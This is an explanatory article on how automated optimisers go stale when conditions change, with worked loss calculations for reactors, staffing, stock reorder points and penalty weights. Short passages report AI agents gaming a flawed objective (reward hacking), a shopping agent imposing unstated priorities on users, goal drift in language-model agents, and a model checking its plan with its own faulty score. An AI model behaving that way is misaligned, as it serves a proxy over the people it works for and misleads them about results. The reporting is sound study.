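# Objective drift and stale models in automated optimisation when operating conditions change

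## What is an automated optimiser, and which parts of it can go out of date?

An automated optimiser is software that repeatedly chooses the actions that score best on a stated objective, according to a model and within constraints, and either carries them out or recommends them to a person. Factories use it to set production rates and equipment settings, retailers to order stock, and airlines to schedule crews. The objective is the quantity to maximise or minimise, including any prices, weights and penalties inside it. The model describes how actions lead to results, for example through a demand forecast, a supplier's lead time (the delay between order and delivery) or an equation for a reactor. A constraint is a limit the actions must respect, such as available staff hours or machine capacity.

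Each of these parts describes the operation as it was at some point in time. TechTarget's *AI didn't break enterprise systems -- it exposed them* lists the conditions that machine learning in supply chains relies on, including stable labour, consistent demand and reliable capacity. When one of those conditions fails, the software can keep running as designed, with no error message, and still make bad decisions. The problem and its fix depend on which part is out of date.

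### The loop in a cooling plant

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes an optimiser that ran the chiller plants of a university campus and a large commercial building. A chiller plant cools the water that cools a building's air. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for learning, from experience, which actions give good results.

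Every five minutes, the system reads the plant's state, which consists of about 50 values such as water temperatures, flow rates and which machines are on. It then samples 100,000 combinations of settings within the equipment's fixed limits. For each combination, a group of neural networks estimates how much energy the plant would use and whether later sensor readings would break any of 24 limits. The system discards combinations with a predicted violation and usually picks the remaining one with the lowest predicted energy use, after penalising those on which the networks disagree. It sometimes tries a less certain option to gather data. The chosen settings go to the building's ordinary control system, whose own safety checks can still change them before they reach the machines.

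The last step, updating, happens much less often. Luo and colleagues retrained the networks once a day on all the data collected up to then. In three-month trials at two sites, the system used about 9% and 13% less energy than the rule-based controllers of Trane, the building-management company that took part.

Daily retraining updated only the model. The objective (use less energy) and the constraints were stored in a separate configuration, and engineers, Trane and the facility managers worked together to revise the constraints by hand.

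### The loop in a stock-ordering system

Stock ordering has the same anatomy with fewer moving parts. In the version that *A Predict-then-Correct Loop Based on Few-Shot Continuous Contextual Bandit for Demand Forecasting* (2026) sets out, a retailer starts each period by looking at its stock and its outstanding orders, then places an order $q_t$, which arrives after a lead time of $L$ periods. Demand $y_t$ comes in at the end of the period, so that net stock moves as

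$$I_{t+1} = I_t + q_{t-L} - y_t.$$

A negative $I$ means customers are waiting. The objective is to minimise cost, which is $h$ for each unit left on the shelf and $b$ for each unit short.

A common way to choose $q_t$ is the order-up-to rule. The system adds the stock on hand to the stock on order, subtracts what it already owes to customers, and orders the difference between this total and a target level. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) calls the total by its standard name, the inventory position. The target has to cover expected demand over the lead time plus the interval between reviews, because the next order could not arrive sooner, and include some safety stock. *Accuracy Is Not Service* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting irregular demand, uses a six-month lead time and a monthly review, so each order depends on a forecast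 of seven months of demand.

The rule fails when the lead time it uses is out of date. Suppose demand runs at 100 units a week, the system reviews weekly, the lead time is two weeks and the safety stock is 60. The target is 3 × 100 + 60 = 360. With 140 units on the shelf, 110 on order and nothing owed to customers, the system orders another 110, and on average the shelf never falls below 60. If the supplier's lead time then rises to four weeks and nobody updates the entry, the same 360 units must last five weeks. Customers want 500 in that time, so the shop ends up 140 short before the next delivery. The software's arithmetic is still correct, but the same shortfall will recur every week until somebody corrects the lead time.

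### Different parts, different clocks

Large plants make decisions in several layers. *Redesigning Decision-Making Architectures to Exploit Multi-Scale Electricity Markets* (Dowling and Zavala) gives their usual timescales as weeks to months for planning, days to weeks for scheduling, hours to days for real-time optimisation (RTO, the layer that recalculates the most profitable setpoints), minutes to hours for supervisory control, and seconds to minutes for the basic control loops. These are the timescales on which each layer makes decisions. The parts a layer uses to make those decisions are updated separately, and how often depends on the part.

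The state is the most up-to-date part of the optimiser. In a plant, sensors update it every few seconds or minutes, while elsewhere stock counts or crew records update it every few hours or days. Decisions can still lag behind the state. For example, the simulated factory in *Beyond recency and magnitude* (2026) plans once a week, and each plan is for production five weeks ahead.

Models go longer between updates. Luo and colleagues retrain daily, but a reactor equation or a lead time typed into a planning system may easily go unchanged for weeks or months. The IEEE Control Systems Society (2019) lists keeping plant models up to date among the major challenges of running an integrated chemical site, and considers it both an organisational and a technical problem. Some designs have no fixed update schedule. In *Real-time optimization with online learning for pressure swing adsorption* (a gas-separation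 process), de Menezes Rebello (2026) starts retraining once the plant's performance has fallen far enough from its level after the last optimisation. Mallick, Boca de Giuli and colleagues (2026) take a similar approach for a simulated district heating network in *Integrated Online Monitoring and Adaptation of Process Model Predictive Controllers*.

The objective often has no update schedule, because each turn of the loop produces evidence only about the model. A meter soon shows whether the predicted energy use was right, but no instrument measures whether energy use was the right thing to minimise, or whether $b$ is still a sensible price for a missing unit. Suppose one of the campus chillers is waiting for a spare part in a hot week, and the facility manager would gladly pay for more electricity to reduce the strain on the others. The optimiser's predictions may be excellent that week,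 but its objective will still count only energy until someone reviews it.

### Stale state, stale model, objective drift

A stale state is an out-of-date record of the present situation, such as a roster that still lists a crew member who has gone home sick. A stale model was adequate when someone fitted it but no longer describes how the operation responds, like the two-week lead time above. Objective drift is a growing gap between the coded objective, which has not changed, and what the operator would now want the optimiser to pursue.

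Constraints do not need a fourth category, because the number in each one comes from the state, a model or the objective. Staff hours come from a roster, which is part of the state, so they are wrong when the roster is out of date. A machine's capacity is often an estimate, which can go out of date as a model does. A cap on overtime expresses what management wants, so it can go out of date as the objective does.

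| Change | What the optimiser still works from | Part that is now wrong | Likely bad decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A supplier's lead time doubles | The old lead time, and a stock target built on it | Model | Orders that are too small |
| A fifth of the staff is absent | A roster with everybody on it | State, and through it the constraint on staff hours | A schedule that needs people who are not there |
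| A machine loses capacity | The machine's rated output | Constraint on capacity; also the model, if each unit now takes more time or energy | A plan the machine cannot finish, with work piling up in front of it |

A change in the machine may call for either a new reading or a new estimate of what the machine can do. A new reading is enough if the machine has broken down and the status record has not been updated. If the machine has worn, the readings may all be current, and only a new estimate will help. None of the three changes makes the objective wrong immediately, but any of them may if it lasts. For example, after a month with a fifth of the staff missing, a manager may care more about which orders go out than about the cost per unit.

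### Concept drift

Where people have fitted the model to data, the research literature has a name for the change that most directly makes it stale. Concept drift, as the term is used from here on, is a change over time in the relation between a model's inputs and the quantity it predicts. The formal definition in Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, is wider. Let $X$ stand for the inputs, say the sensor readings in a chemical process, and $y$ for the quantity to predict, say the quality of the product. Drift has occurred between times $t_0$ and $t_1$ if, for some $X$,

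$$p_{t_0}(X, y) \neq p_{t_1}(X, y),$$

where $p$ is the joint probability of seeing those inputs and that result together. This covers two quite different events. In real drift, $p(y \mid X)$ changes: the same readings now go with a different quality. In virtual drift only $p(X)$ changes: the readings themselves are unusual, but what they imply is the same as before.

A cooling plant can have either kind of drift. An exceptionally hot week brings inputs that were rare in the model's training data, which alone may make its predictions less accurate. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) gives the similar example of a weather model trained only on autumn data that now receives winter data. If scale clogs a heat exchanger, the plant uses more power than it used to, even when the weather, load and settings are all ordinary. This is real drift, and it need not show in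 the inputs, so detecting it requires comparing predictions with outcomes, which take time to arrive.

Even a clear sign of drift does not show what has changed. Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, point out that changes with different causes can look alike in the joint distribution yet need different remedies. In their medical example, severely ill patients are more likely to receive a treatment and less likely to recover. If the mix of mild and severe cases shifts, the recorded link between treatment and recovery shifts too, even though the treatment's effect on each kind of patient is unchanged. This can mislead an optimiser because it acts on such links. For example, if a shop mostly discounts in slow weeks and those weeks become more common, discounts may appear less effective even though their effect has not changed. Barboza and colleagues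 also describe a case in which a new tax starts to affect demand that had depended on price alone, so the model now needs an input it lacks.

### Abrupt, gradual and recurring change

Changes also differ in how they unfold over time. An abrupt change replaces one relation with another at once. Examples are a new sensor with a different calibration (Gama and colleagues) and a sudden equipment failure (Khan and Sadaoui). A gradual change happens slowly, as when machinery wears. The two surveys define "gradual" differently. Gama and colleagues reserve it for a period in which the old and new relations alternate, and call a slowly wearing sensor "incremental". Khan and Sadaoui call declining machinery "gradual" and note that some researchers treat incremental change as a variant of gradual change. The difference matters little to an operator, so "gradual" can cover both. A recurring change brings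 back an earlier relation, as holiday shopping does every year. Gama and colleagues class a single odd reading or late delivery as an outlier, which calls for no adaptation.

Luo and colleagues' chillers went through several of these changes. Scale, dirt and corrosion lower a chiller's performance over months or years, and efficiency jumps back when somebody cleans the heat exchanger. Cleaning helps the plant but can make the model less accurate, because the model was trained on months of data from a dirty exchanger. Temperature sensors also drift slowly, and their readings jump when somebody recalibrates them. *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* (2026) lists maintenance and changes of material lot among the upstream events that future work should try to link to declining model performance. Some chiller plants also have a recurring change.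 In cold enough weather, they can cool the water without running the compressors, and different settings and limits then apply.

How to use old data depends on how conditions change over time. Last month's records may mislead after an abrupt change, but last winter's records become useful again when conditions follow a recurring pattern.

### Bugs, attacks and objectives wrong from the start

An optimiser is stale if the same software, with the same settings, would have decided well under the conditions it was set up for. A software bug is a different problem, because the program does something other than what its design prescribes and would have decided badly even under those conditions. An attack is different too, because somebody has deliberately falsified the data or tampered with the settings.

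The third related problem is an objective that was badly written from the start, which an optimiser may then exploit. Researchers call this exploitation specification gaming or reward hacking. *Agent Drift* (2026) describes it as behaviour that satisfies a nearby target, such as finishing the task, while departing from what people wanted. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), citing earlier work on AI safety, lists misspecified goals, reward hacking and distributional shift as separate risks. Only distributional shift, a change in the data a system encounters, belongs with staleness.

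The cooling trials had two faults that were present from the start, so neither was a case of going out of date. Some constraints were so tight that both the optimiser and the ordinary controller broke them. Early versions of the model also often ignored the proposed settings, because the historical data came from a controller that rarely varied them. It might be hard to tell from the energy bill alone whether such faults were there from the start or developed later.

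Some faults are hard to classify as either original mistakes or settings that went out of date. For example, if somebody carelessly leaves the penalty for unmet orders at zero, the setting is wrong from the first day, but it does no visible harm while supplies are plentiful, and nobody notices it until conditions change.

### A term without a settled meaning

"Objective drift" has no agreed meaning, and some current uses are close to the opposite of the definition above. In *PRAXIS* (2026), a mathematical work on models that improve themselves, the coded training objective itself changes, and "objective drift" is the size of that change from one step to the next: $\delta_t = \sup_\theta |F_{t+1}(\theta) - F_t(\theta)|$, the largest difference between the new objective $F_{t+1}$ and the old one $F_t$ over all possible parameter settings $\theta$.

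In *CAVEAT* (2026), a study of AI agents that shop for users, the objective drifts when an agent replaces the user's wishes with a priority the user never stated. *CAVEAT* tested this by swapping the order of two equally weighted preferences, such as low weight and long battery life in a laptop. Among the products it had looked at, the agent bought the one that was best on the first-named preference in 45 of 50 runs with one order and 41 of 50 with the other.

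*Multi²* (2026) uses "objective drift" for agents that lose track of a goal over a long exchange, and *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) uses it in much the same way. The better name for this is goal drift, in which a language-model agent itself departs from its assigned goal over a long run. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) distinguishes goal drift from a mere loss of accuracy. The military study adds that testers have no standard criterion for telling goal drift from acceptable adaptation, such as a change of priorities after new intelligence.

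Objective drift, as used here, means that the operator's view of what is worth pursuing has changed, while the objective in the optimiser's code has stayed the same since installation. The software still optimises for that original objective, so an engineer who compares today's settings with the original ones will find no difference.

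## How much does an out-of-date model or plan cost?

The cost of an out-of-date model or plan is the gap between the result an operation gets and the best result it could still get under present conditions. Skogestad (2000) calls this gap the "loss" in *Plantwide control*, a paper about which quantities a chemical plant should hold constant. When conditions worsen, the loss is smaller than the drop in profit, because part of that drop would have happened anyway. For example, if a fifth of the staff stays at home, output will fall even if the planner has perfect information.

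The same error can do almost no harm in one operation and lose most of the output in another. Much depends on whether the best decision is at a limit, and on how quickly conditions change compared with the time needed to make a new plan.

### Small errors away from any limit

Suppose an operator chooses the temperature $u$ of a reactor. The profit $\varphi(u, \theta)$ also depends on a condition $\theta$ that the operator cannot choose, such as the state of the catalyst. *From Real-Time Optimization Techniques to an Autopilot for Steady-State Processes* (Papasavvas, 2021) lists catalyst decay among the disturbances that industrial systems have to handle, along with market fluctuations and unexpected changes in flow rates. At the best temperature, the slope of the profit with respect to $u$, written $\varphi_u$, is zero, so running the reactor slightly warmer or cooler barely changes the profit.

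Now $\theta$ changes by $\delta$ while the model still contains the old value. The curve's slope at the old temperature changes from zero to about $\varphi_{u\theta}\,\delta$, where $\varphi_{u\theta}$ is the change in slope per unit of $\theta$. Moving the temperature by one unit changes the slope by the curvature $\varphi_{uu}$, which is negative at a maximum. The best temperature has therefore moved by about $\varphi_{u\theta}\,\delta / |\varphi_{uu}|$.

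Near its peak the profit curve is close to a parabola, which falls by half the curvature times the squared distance from the peak. Keeping the old temperature therefore costs

$$L \approx \frac{1}{2}\,|\varphi_{uu}| \left(\frac{\varphi_{u\theta}\,\delta}{|\varphi_{uu}|}\right)^2 = \frac{(\varphi_{u\theta})^2}{2\,|\varphi_{uu}|}\;\delta^2 .$$

In *Self-Optimizing Control*, Jäschke, Cao and Kariwala derive the general version, which uses matrices instead of single numbers and covers many settings at once.

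Small errors cost little because the loss grows with the square of the error. Suppose a reactor earns $5{,}000 - 2(u - \theta)^2$ an hour, where $\theta$ is the best temperature for the catalyst. Here $\varphi_{uu} = -4$ and $\varphi_{u\theta} = 4$, so the hourly loss is $2\delta^2$. If the model is wrong by 3 degrees, the plant loses 18 an hour, which is less than half a percent of its profit. An error of 6 degrees costs 72 an hour, and one of 30 degrees costs 1,800. If the catalyst ages steadily and nobody updates the model, the loss starts small but grows quickly, and after ten weeks the plant loses a hundred times as much per hour as it did after one.

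For the same tilt, a larger curvature makes the loss smaller. A given error in temperature causes a larger loss on a sharp peak than on a flat one, but the tilt also moves the best temperature less, and this second effect is stronger.

A simulation in *A tale of perfect fit and phantom optima* (2026) supports the idea that small parameter errors cost little. It fitted a model to data from a simulated chemical plant, with random measurement errors of 0%, 0.1% or 1%, and then optimised the plant using the fitted model. The lost profit was negligible at every error level. However, the model had a large advantage because its equations had the same form as the plant's, so only their parameters needed estimating. Del Rio Chanona, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Real-Time Optimization Meets Bayesian Optimization and Derivative-Free Optimization* that a model's optimum can lie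 far from the plant's when the model lacks something that affects the real plant. For example, a catalyst that ages as expected changes only a parameter, but a new side reaction changes the equations, and then there may be no small $\delta$ to put into the formula.

The loss also depends on what the old plan holds constant. Jäschke and colleagues give a small example in which the objective to minimise is $(u - d)^2$, where $u$ is the input the controller adjusts and $d$ is a disturbance. The disturbance and the measurement errors have a combined size of at most one. Holding a direct measurement of $u$ at its old value gives a loss of up to 2. Holding a sensor reading that responds to both $u$ and $d$ gives a loss of at most 0.26, because the controller has to adjust $u$ when the disturbance moves the reading. Holding a third reading constant can give a loss of 100, even though its best value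 never changes, because it responds so weakly to $u$ that a small measurement error sends $u$ far off. Skogestad's everyday example of good quantities to hold constant is the oven temperature and baking time in a cookbook.

The formula assumes that the change is small, the profit curve is smooth, and the plant is close to a steady state. It also assumes that the decision can be adjusted by small amounts, so Jäschke and colleagues exclude choices such as when to switch a pump on or off. This leaves out much of crew and production scheduling, where a person either works a shift or does not. Finally, the formula assumes that the same constraints apply before and after the change, which is often the assumption that fails.

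### Why limits change the calculation

Optimisers tend to push an operation against its limits. If each extra tonne earns money, the software raises output until it reaches a limit on something, such as feed, heat, staff or storage. *A mixed-integer formulation for back-off under constrained predictive control* states that the economic optimum of a chemical plant generally lies where constraints intersect. Skogestad also calls this common, at least where the plant's behaviour is not too nonlinear.

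At such a point the profit curve is not level. It is still rising when it meets the limit, and its steepness there is the limit's shadow price, meaning the extra profit that the best plan would earn if the limit loosened by one unit. If a limit loosens by $\delta$ and the plan stays the same, the operation misses about

$$L \approx \lambda\,\delta,$$

where $\lambda$ is the shadow price. Halving the error now only halves the loss, whereas away from a limit it would cut the loss to a quarter. If the limit tightens instead, the old plan becomes impossible, and the loss depends on what people do when they run out of hours, stock or capacity partway through.

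An out-of-date model or plan does not always cost much when a plant operates at a limit. Skogestad describes a distillation column, which separates a liquid mixture by boiling it. When the top product is the valuable one and energy is cheap, the column should run at the highest vapour flow it can take, with the top product only just pure enough to sell. The controllers can track both limits directly, for instance by using the pressure drop across the column as a sign that it is about to flood. As long as these are the right limits to track, nobody has to recalculate anything and the loss is zero.

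The arrangement can fail when prices change. If the bottom product becomes more valuable and energy more expensive, the best operating point may move away from both limits, but the controllers will still keep the column at them. *Generalized Global Self-Optimizing Control for Chemical Processes* (2026) criticises one design method for assuming that engineers know which constraints apply and that these never change.

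Plants also lose profit by operating at a distance from their limits. *Effect of disturbances in optimizing control* (1996) calculates how far fixed settings must stay from the best point so that no expected disturbance breaks a constraint, and treats the lost profit as the cost of that safety. A plant can therefore lose money whether an outdated limit is too loose or too strict, although crossing a limit usually has worse consequences than staying too far inside it.

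### A production plan with too few staff

An invented workshop makes two products. Each unit of A earns 40 and takes two staff hours and one machine hour. Each unit of B earns 30 and takes one hour of each. With 100 staff hours and 80 machine hours a day, the optimiser has to

$$\text{maximise } 40A + 30B \quad \text{subject to} \quad 2A + B \le 100, \quad A + B \le 80 .$$

The best plan uses every hour of both kinds. It makes 20 of A and 60 of B and earns 2,600.

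The shadow price of labour is what the workshop loses when one staff hour is missing and the planner adapts as well as possible. The cheapest adjustment is to make one fewer A and one more B, which frees two staff hours, uses one of them again and leaves machine use unchanged. The workshop gives up 40 and gains 30, so the missing hour costs 10. The same reasoning gives a shadow price of 20 for a machine hour.

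Suppose illness now cuts the staff hours to 80. A new plan would make 80 of B and no A, and earn 2,400. That is 200 less than before, or 10 for each of the 20 missing hours, and no software could have avoided this loss. But the optimiser still has 100 staff hours on its roster, so it issues the old plan, and the workers start with A as usual. The 20 units of A take 40 staff hours, which leaves enough time for only 40 of B, and the day earns 2,000. The shortage accounts for 200 of the 600 drop, and the stale plan for the other 400.

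Under the old plan, the workshop loses one unit of B, worth 30, for each missing hour. A new plan would have limited that loss to 10, so the out-of-date plan costs 20 for every missing hour, including the first. The reactor's losses, by contrast, were small at first.

| Hours available | Best plan now | Value of best plan | Value of old plan, A first | Cost of the shortage | Cost of staleness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
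| 100 staff, 80 machine | 20 A, 60 B | 2,600 | 2,600 | 0 | 0 |
| 80 staff, 80 machine | 80 B | 2,400 | 2,000 | 200 | 400 |
| 100 staff, 60 machine | 40 A, 20 B | 2,200 | 2,000 | 400 | 200 |
| 60 staff, 80 machine | 60 B | 1,800 | 1,400 | 800 | 400 |

In the two middle rows, the workshop makes 20 of A and 40 of B and earns 2,000, so a manager can't tell from the day's takings how much of the drop the outdated plan caused. It caused two thirds when staff were missing but only one third when machine hours were missing, with the shortage itself causing the rest. Better software would therefore recover much less in the second case.

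The loss from an out-of-date plan also depends on which product the workers make first. If they start with B when staff are short, they make 60 of B and 10 of A and earn 2,200, which halves the loss. If they start with B when machine time is short, they make 60 of B, run out of machine time before they reach A, and earn only 1,800. A fixed rule for what to make first can therefore reduce the loss from one kind of shortage and increase it for another.

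Shadow prices can also go out of date. The figure of 10 for labour holds only between 80 and 160 staff hours. Below 80, the workshop has already stopped making A, so each further hour lost means one less unit of B, at a cost of 30. A manager who relied on the old price would estimate the cost of losing 40 hours at 400, but the actual cost is 800, as shown in the last row of the table.

The example assumes that the workshop can sell everything it makes at fixed margins, that it can make fractions of a unit, and that a new plan costs nothing. It also includes no penalty for failing to deliver promised orders, so the new plan for 80 staff hours, which drops A completely, is the best choice only if the workshop hasn't promised any A to customers that day.

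### A reorder point with the wrong lead time

An out-of-date model or plan can also be expensive where the outcome changes smoothly, if the change is large enough. A reorder-point rule places an order whenever the inventory position falls to a set level. Suppose a shop's weekly demand averages 100 units with a standard deviation of 30, its supplier delivers in two weeks, and its reorder point is 270 units.

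Demand over two weeks averages 200. Its standard deviation is $30\sqrt{2} \approx 42$, because good and bad weeks partly cancel out. The reorder point is 70 units above the average, or 1.65 standard deviations, so the chance that the shop can cover demand until the delivery arrives is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{270 - 200}{42.4}\right) \approx 95\%,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

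If the lead time becomes four weeks, average demand over the wait rises to 400 and the standard deviation to 60. The reorder point is now 130 units below the average, and

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{270 - 400}{60}\right) \approx 1.5\% .$$

The average shortage just before each delivery rises from about one unit to about 130. A one-day delay would have lowered the chance of covering demand only to about 90%, but a one-week delay would have lowered it to 28%. The shop needs a reorder point of about 499 to get back to 95% with the four-week lead time.

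An error in the other direction does much less harm. If the supplier starts delivering in one week, a reorder point of 149 would be enough, so the old setting leaves about 120 unnecessary units on the shelf. The shop pays to store them, but its customers are unaffected.

Some of the shortage after a delay is unavoidable, just as some of the workshop's drop in profit was. Suppose the shop's inventory position is 300 when the supplier announces the four-week lead time. Even an order placed immediately will take four weeks to arrive, and customers will ask for about 400 units in that time, so the shop will run about 100 short whatever it does. The cost of staleness comes afterwards, while the system continues to order at 270.

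These figures are based on five assumptions: demand follows a normal distribution, each week's sales are independent of the last, the supplier always takes exactly four weeks, the system checks stock continuously, and customers wait for late goods. Real delays often make several of these assumptions false at once. Customers who hear about a shortage may order extra, and a supplier in trouble rarely delivers on a regular schedule.

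### When plans take too long to compute

In the cases so far, the optimiser could have produced a good plan at any time with the right numbers. Sometimes, though, conditions change again before it finishes.

Suppose a plan takes $S = 30$ minutes to compute, and that material changes, meaning those that make the calculation worthless, arrive at random at an average rate of $\lambda$ per hour. After each change the optimiser starts again from the beginning. Wang and Lu (2026), in *On Completion Times under Memoryless Catastrophe*, analyse tasks of this kind. An attempt succeeds if no change arrives for half an hour, which has probability $p = e^{-\lambda S}$. On average the optimiser needs $1/p$ attempts, and an attempt lasts $(1-p)/\lambda$ hours, counting those that a change cuts short. Multiplying the two gives the expected completion time:

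$$E[T] = \frac{1-p}{\lambda p} = \frac{e^{\lambda S} - 1}{\lambda}.$$

At one change an hour, the optimiser takes an average of 39 minutes to finish, only nine more than it would without interruptions. At ten changes an hour, it takes an average of nearly 15 hours and 148 attempts, most of which last only a few minutes.

| Changes per hour | Expected time to a finished plan | Share of time with a current plan |
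|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 minutes | 61% |
| 2 | 52 minutes | 37% |
| 5 | 2 hours 14 minutes | 8% |
| 10 | 14 hours 44 minutes | 0.7% |

The share of time with a current plan, shown in the last column, is lower than the completion time alone might suggest, because a finished plan also goes out of date. At ten changes an hour, the plan that took 15 hours to produce stays current for six minutes on average. The share equals $e^{-\lambda S}$, which is also the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

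The key quantity is the product $\lambda S$, the average number of changes during one calculation. A faster solver therefore helps most when changes are most frequent. At one change an hour, cutting the solving time from 30 minutes to 15 reduces the expected wait from 39 minutes to 17. At ten changes an hour, it reduces the wait from nearly 15 hours to 67 minutes. $S$ includes the time needed to collect data and get a plan approved, as well as computing time.

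Completion times vary widely around these averages. Wang and Lu show that when any one attempt is unlikely to succeed, the completion time approximately follows an exponential distribution. At ten changes an hour, half of all plans would be ready within about 10 hours, but one in twenty would take more than 44 hours.

The calculation assumes that changes arrive at a constant average rate. *Time inhomogeneity in longest gap and longest run problems* (2015) points out that the rate of interruptions may instead vary with the time of day, for example when the load on a system rises and falls. An airline that faces ten changes an hour during a morning storm may face one an hour by night, and could then have a plan much sooner than the formula predicts.

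A fixed solving time is a stronger assumption, since some scheduling problems are much harder than others. Asmussen, Fiorini and colleagues (2007), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Total Times For Jobs That Must Start Over*, studied jobs of varying length that have to start over after a failure. If job length has no upper limit, very long total times are much more common than under an exponential distribution. Suppose solving times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 minutes, and a hard problem stays equally hard after every restart. With two or more changes an hour, the expected completion time is infinite, because a few very long problems are almost never solved before the next change.

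If each change instead produces a new problem with a new solving time, the optimiser has a fresh chance of an easy problem after every restart, and the average wait stays at 30 minutes however often conditions change. Real cases probably lie between the two. A large network is hard to schedule on any day, but some disruptions may still be easier to repair than others.

Assuming that the optimiser loses all its progress may also be too pessimistic. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing (2013)* finds that the best way for a computing job to save its progress is to divide the work into equal parts and save after each one. If the half-hour calculation could run as six five-minute stages, the expected time at ten changes an hour would fall from nearly 15 hours to 47 minutes, ignoring the time needed to save. This works after a computer crash because the task is still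 the same, but it works for an optimiser only if the finished stages remain valid under the new conditions.

If operators use a plan that took half an hour to calculate, and conditions change ten times an hour, the plan won't account for five changes on average. It may still be nearly as good as a current plan if those changes are small shifts in a reactor's best temperature, but it may be impossible to carry out if crew members can no longer reach their aircraft, as in the collapse of Southwest Airlines' schedule in December 2022.

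## How can an objective become wrong when nobody has changed it?

An objective's prices, weights and penalties represent somebody's judgement of what things were worth under past conditions. When conditions change, that judgement can become wrong even though the numbers stay the same. This differs from what happened when illness hit the workshop and the supplier slowed down, because the operators' goals stayed the same and only the software's facts were out of date.

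Many of these numbers were rough to begin with, such as the penalty $b$ for each unit short in a stock-ordering system. Liberopoulos, Tsikis and Delikouras (2010), in *Backorder penalty cost coefficient "b"*, call it a postulated value supposed to reflect the future loss of customers' goodwill. Selmi, Jemai and colleagues (2019), in *Literature Review on Shortage Cost Modeling in Inventory Management*, stress that the best stock policy depends on this cost and that it is hard to quantify. A company may therefore settle on whatever value produces sensible orders at the time.

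### A penalty for late orders

Suppose a warehouse has orders that will miss their delivery date. Its optimiser can delay an order, at a coded penalty of 5, or ship it express for 20. Customers normally barely mind a delay, so 5 is about right and delaying is the better choice. During a shortage, customers have no stock of their own to fall back on, and the true cost of a delay rises to 60. The optimiser keeps delaying orders because the coded penalty is still 5, even though express shipping is now the better choice.

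For 1,000 orders, the optimiser calculates a cost of 5,000, but the true cost is 60,000. Even with the right penalty, the bill would still have risen from 5,000 to 20,000, the cost of express shipping. The shortage therefore accounts for 15,000 of the increase, and the old penalty accounts for the other 40,000.

| True cost of one delay | Reported cost | True cost of delaying | Cost of the best choice | Loss from the old penalty |
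|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 |
| 15 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 15,000 | 0 |
| 20 | 5,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 0 |
| 30 | 5,000 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| 60 | 5,000 | 60,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 |

The decisions stay correct until the true cost passes 20. At 15 the penalty is already too low by a factor of three, but a correct penalty would lead to the same decision. Years of good decisions in the warehouse therefore do little to confirm the penalty, since they are compatible with any true cost up to 20. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) makes this point about objectives in general. It treats a coded objective as evidence of what its designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind. If two objectives would have produced similar behaviour in those situations, both are equally plausible accounts of what the designer meant.

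The threshold is this sharp only because every order costs the same to ship. If express quotes were spread evenly between 0 and 40, the optimiser would make the wrong choice for some orders as soon as the true cost rose above 5. The loss on 1,000 orders would be about 300 at a true cost of 10 and 2,800 at 20.

Even a perfect forecast of which orders would be late, and by how many days, would not help, because the optimiser would still count each delay as 5. Lateness has become a term that is nominally present but practically irrelevant, a problem described in *OptArgus* (2026), which presents a system for finding errors in optimisation models written by language models.

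The optimiser's own report does not show the loss either, because it uses the same penalty. *ORAgentBench* (2026), a test of language-model agents on planning problems, gives an example where the objective was wrong from the start. The language model Qwen misread how a score should fall with travel time, and gave a 30-minute trip 0.85 instead of 0.35. Its program used this faulty score both to choose improvements and to check the final plan, so further optimisation only improved the wrong quantity. In the warehouse, the loss would show up only in measures outside the objective, such as complaints or repeat orders.

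Overstating the penalty can never waste more than the express price, while understating it has no such limit. If the coded penalty is 60 and the true cost is 5, the optimiser spends 20 on express shipping to avoid a cost of 5, wasting 15 per order. The warehouse also doesn't need a precise figure, since a manager who thinks a delay costs between 30 and 90 already knows enough to ship express.

### A penalty that stays put while other prices move

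A weight can also go out of date when somebody changes a number it is compared with. PJM, which runs the electricity grid in thirteen US states and the District of Columbia, had a "reserve penalty factor" in its market. FERC (2020), the federal energy regulator, describes this as the most PJM will spend within the market to obtain one more megawatt of reserves, the spare generating capacity it can call on at short notice. The main factor was $850 per megawatt-hour, but FERC had told PJM to let generators offer energy at up to $2,000. A plant that stays in reserve gives up the chance to sell its energy, and PJM argued in 2019 that $850 could now be less than the plant gives up. PJM (2022) explained that the market will not buy enough reserves if they cost more than the penalty.

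FERC agreed in May 2020 but reversed itself in December 2021. According to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Reverses Certain Changes to PJM Reserve Market in Voluntary Remand Proceeding* (2022), FERC relied on evidence from PJM's independent market monitor that short-run marginal costs had rarely exceeded $850. As in the warehouse example, a low penalty does no harm while actual costs stay below it. However, reserves may matter most in the rare hours when costs rise above it. PJM also estimated that its whole package of changes, including the higher penalty, would add about $556 million a year to energy and reserve bills.

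FERC's *Order on Remand* (2026) left the reversal in place. Nearly seven years had passed since PJM's complaint, and FERC noted that market conditions had changed significantly and that the 2019 record on whether the penalty was out of date "may be stale". One commissioner dissented because she could not judge the right rate on such a record.

### Things nobody priced because there were plenty

Designers also leave things out of an objective because they never had to think about them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a robot whose designer expects only grass and dirt paths. Its objective rewards reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass but includes nothing about lava, so in simulation the robot drives straight through lava. A second robot goes around the lava because it treats its objective as evidence about the designer's wishes and avoids risks where that evidence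 is lacking.

In a factory or an airline, the quantity missing from the objective is more often something that used to be plentiful, such as rested staff, spare parts or spare machine time. A flight optimiser that takes little account of crews may work well as long as enough crews are in the right places.

Standard optimisation gives such reserves no value. If a plan does not use up a resource, one more unit of that resource would not improve the plan, so the resource's shadow price is zero. Suppose the workshop from the earlier example has 100 staff hours and 120 machine hours. Its best plan is to make 100 of product B, which earns 3,000 and leaves 20 machine hours idle. If the workshop could save 10 a day by giving up those hours, a cost-minimising optimiser would recommend doing so.

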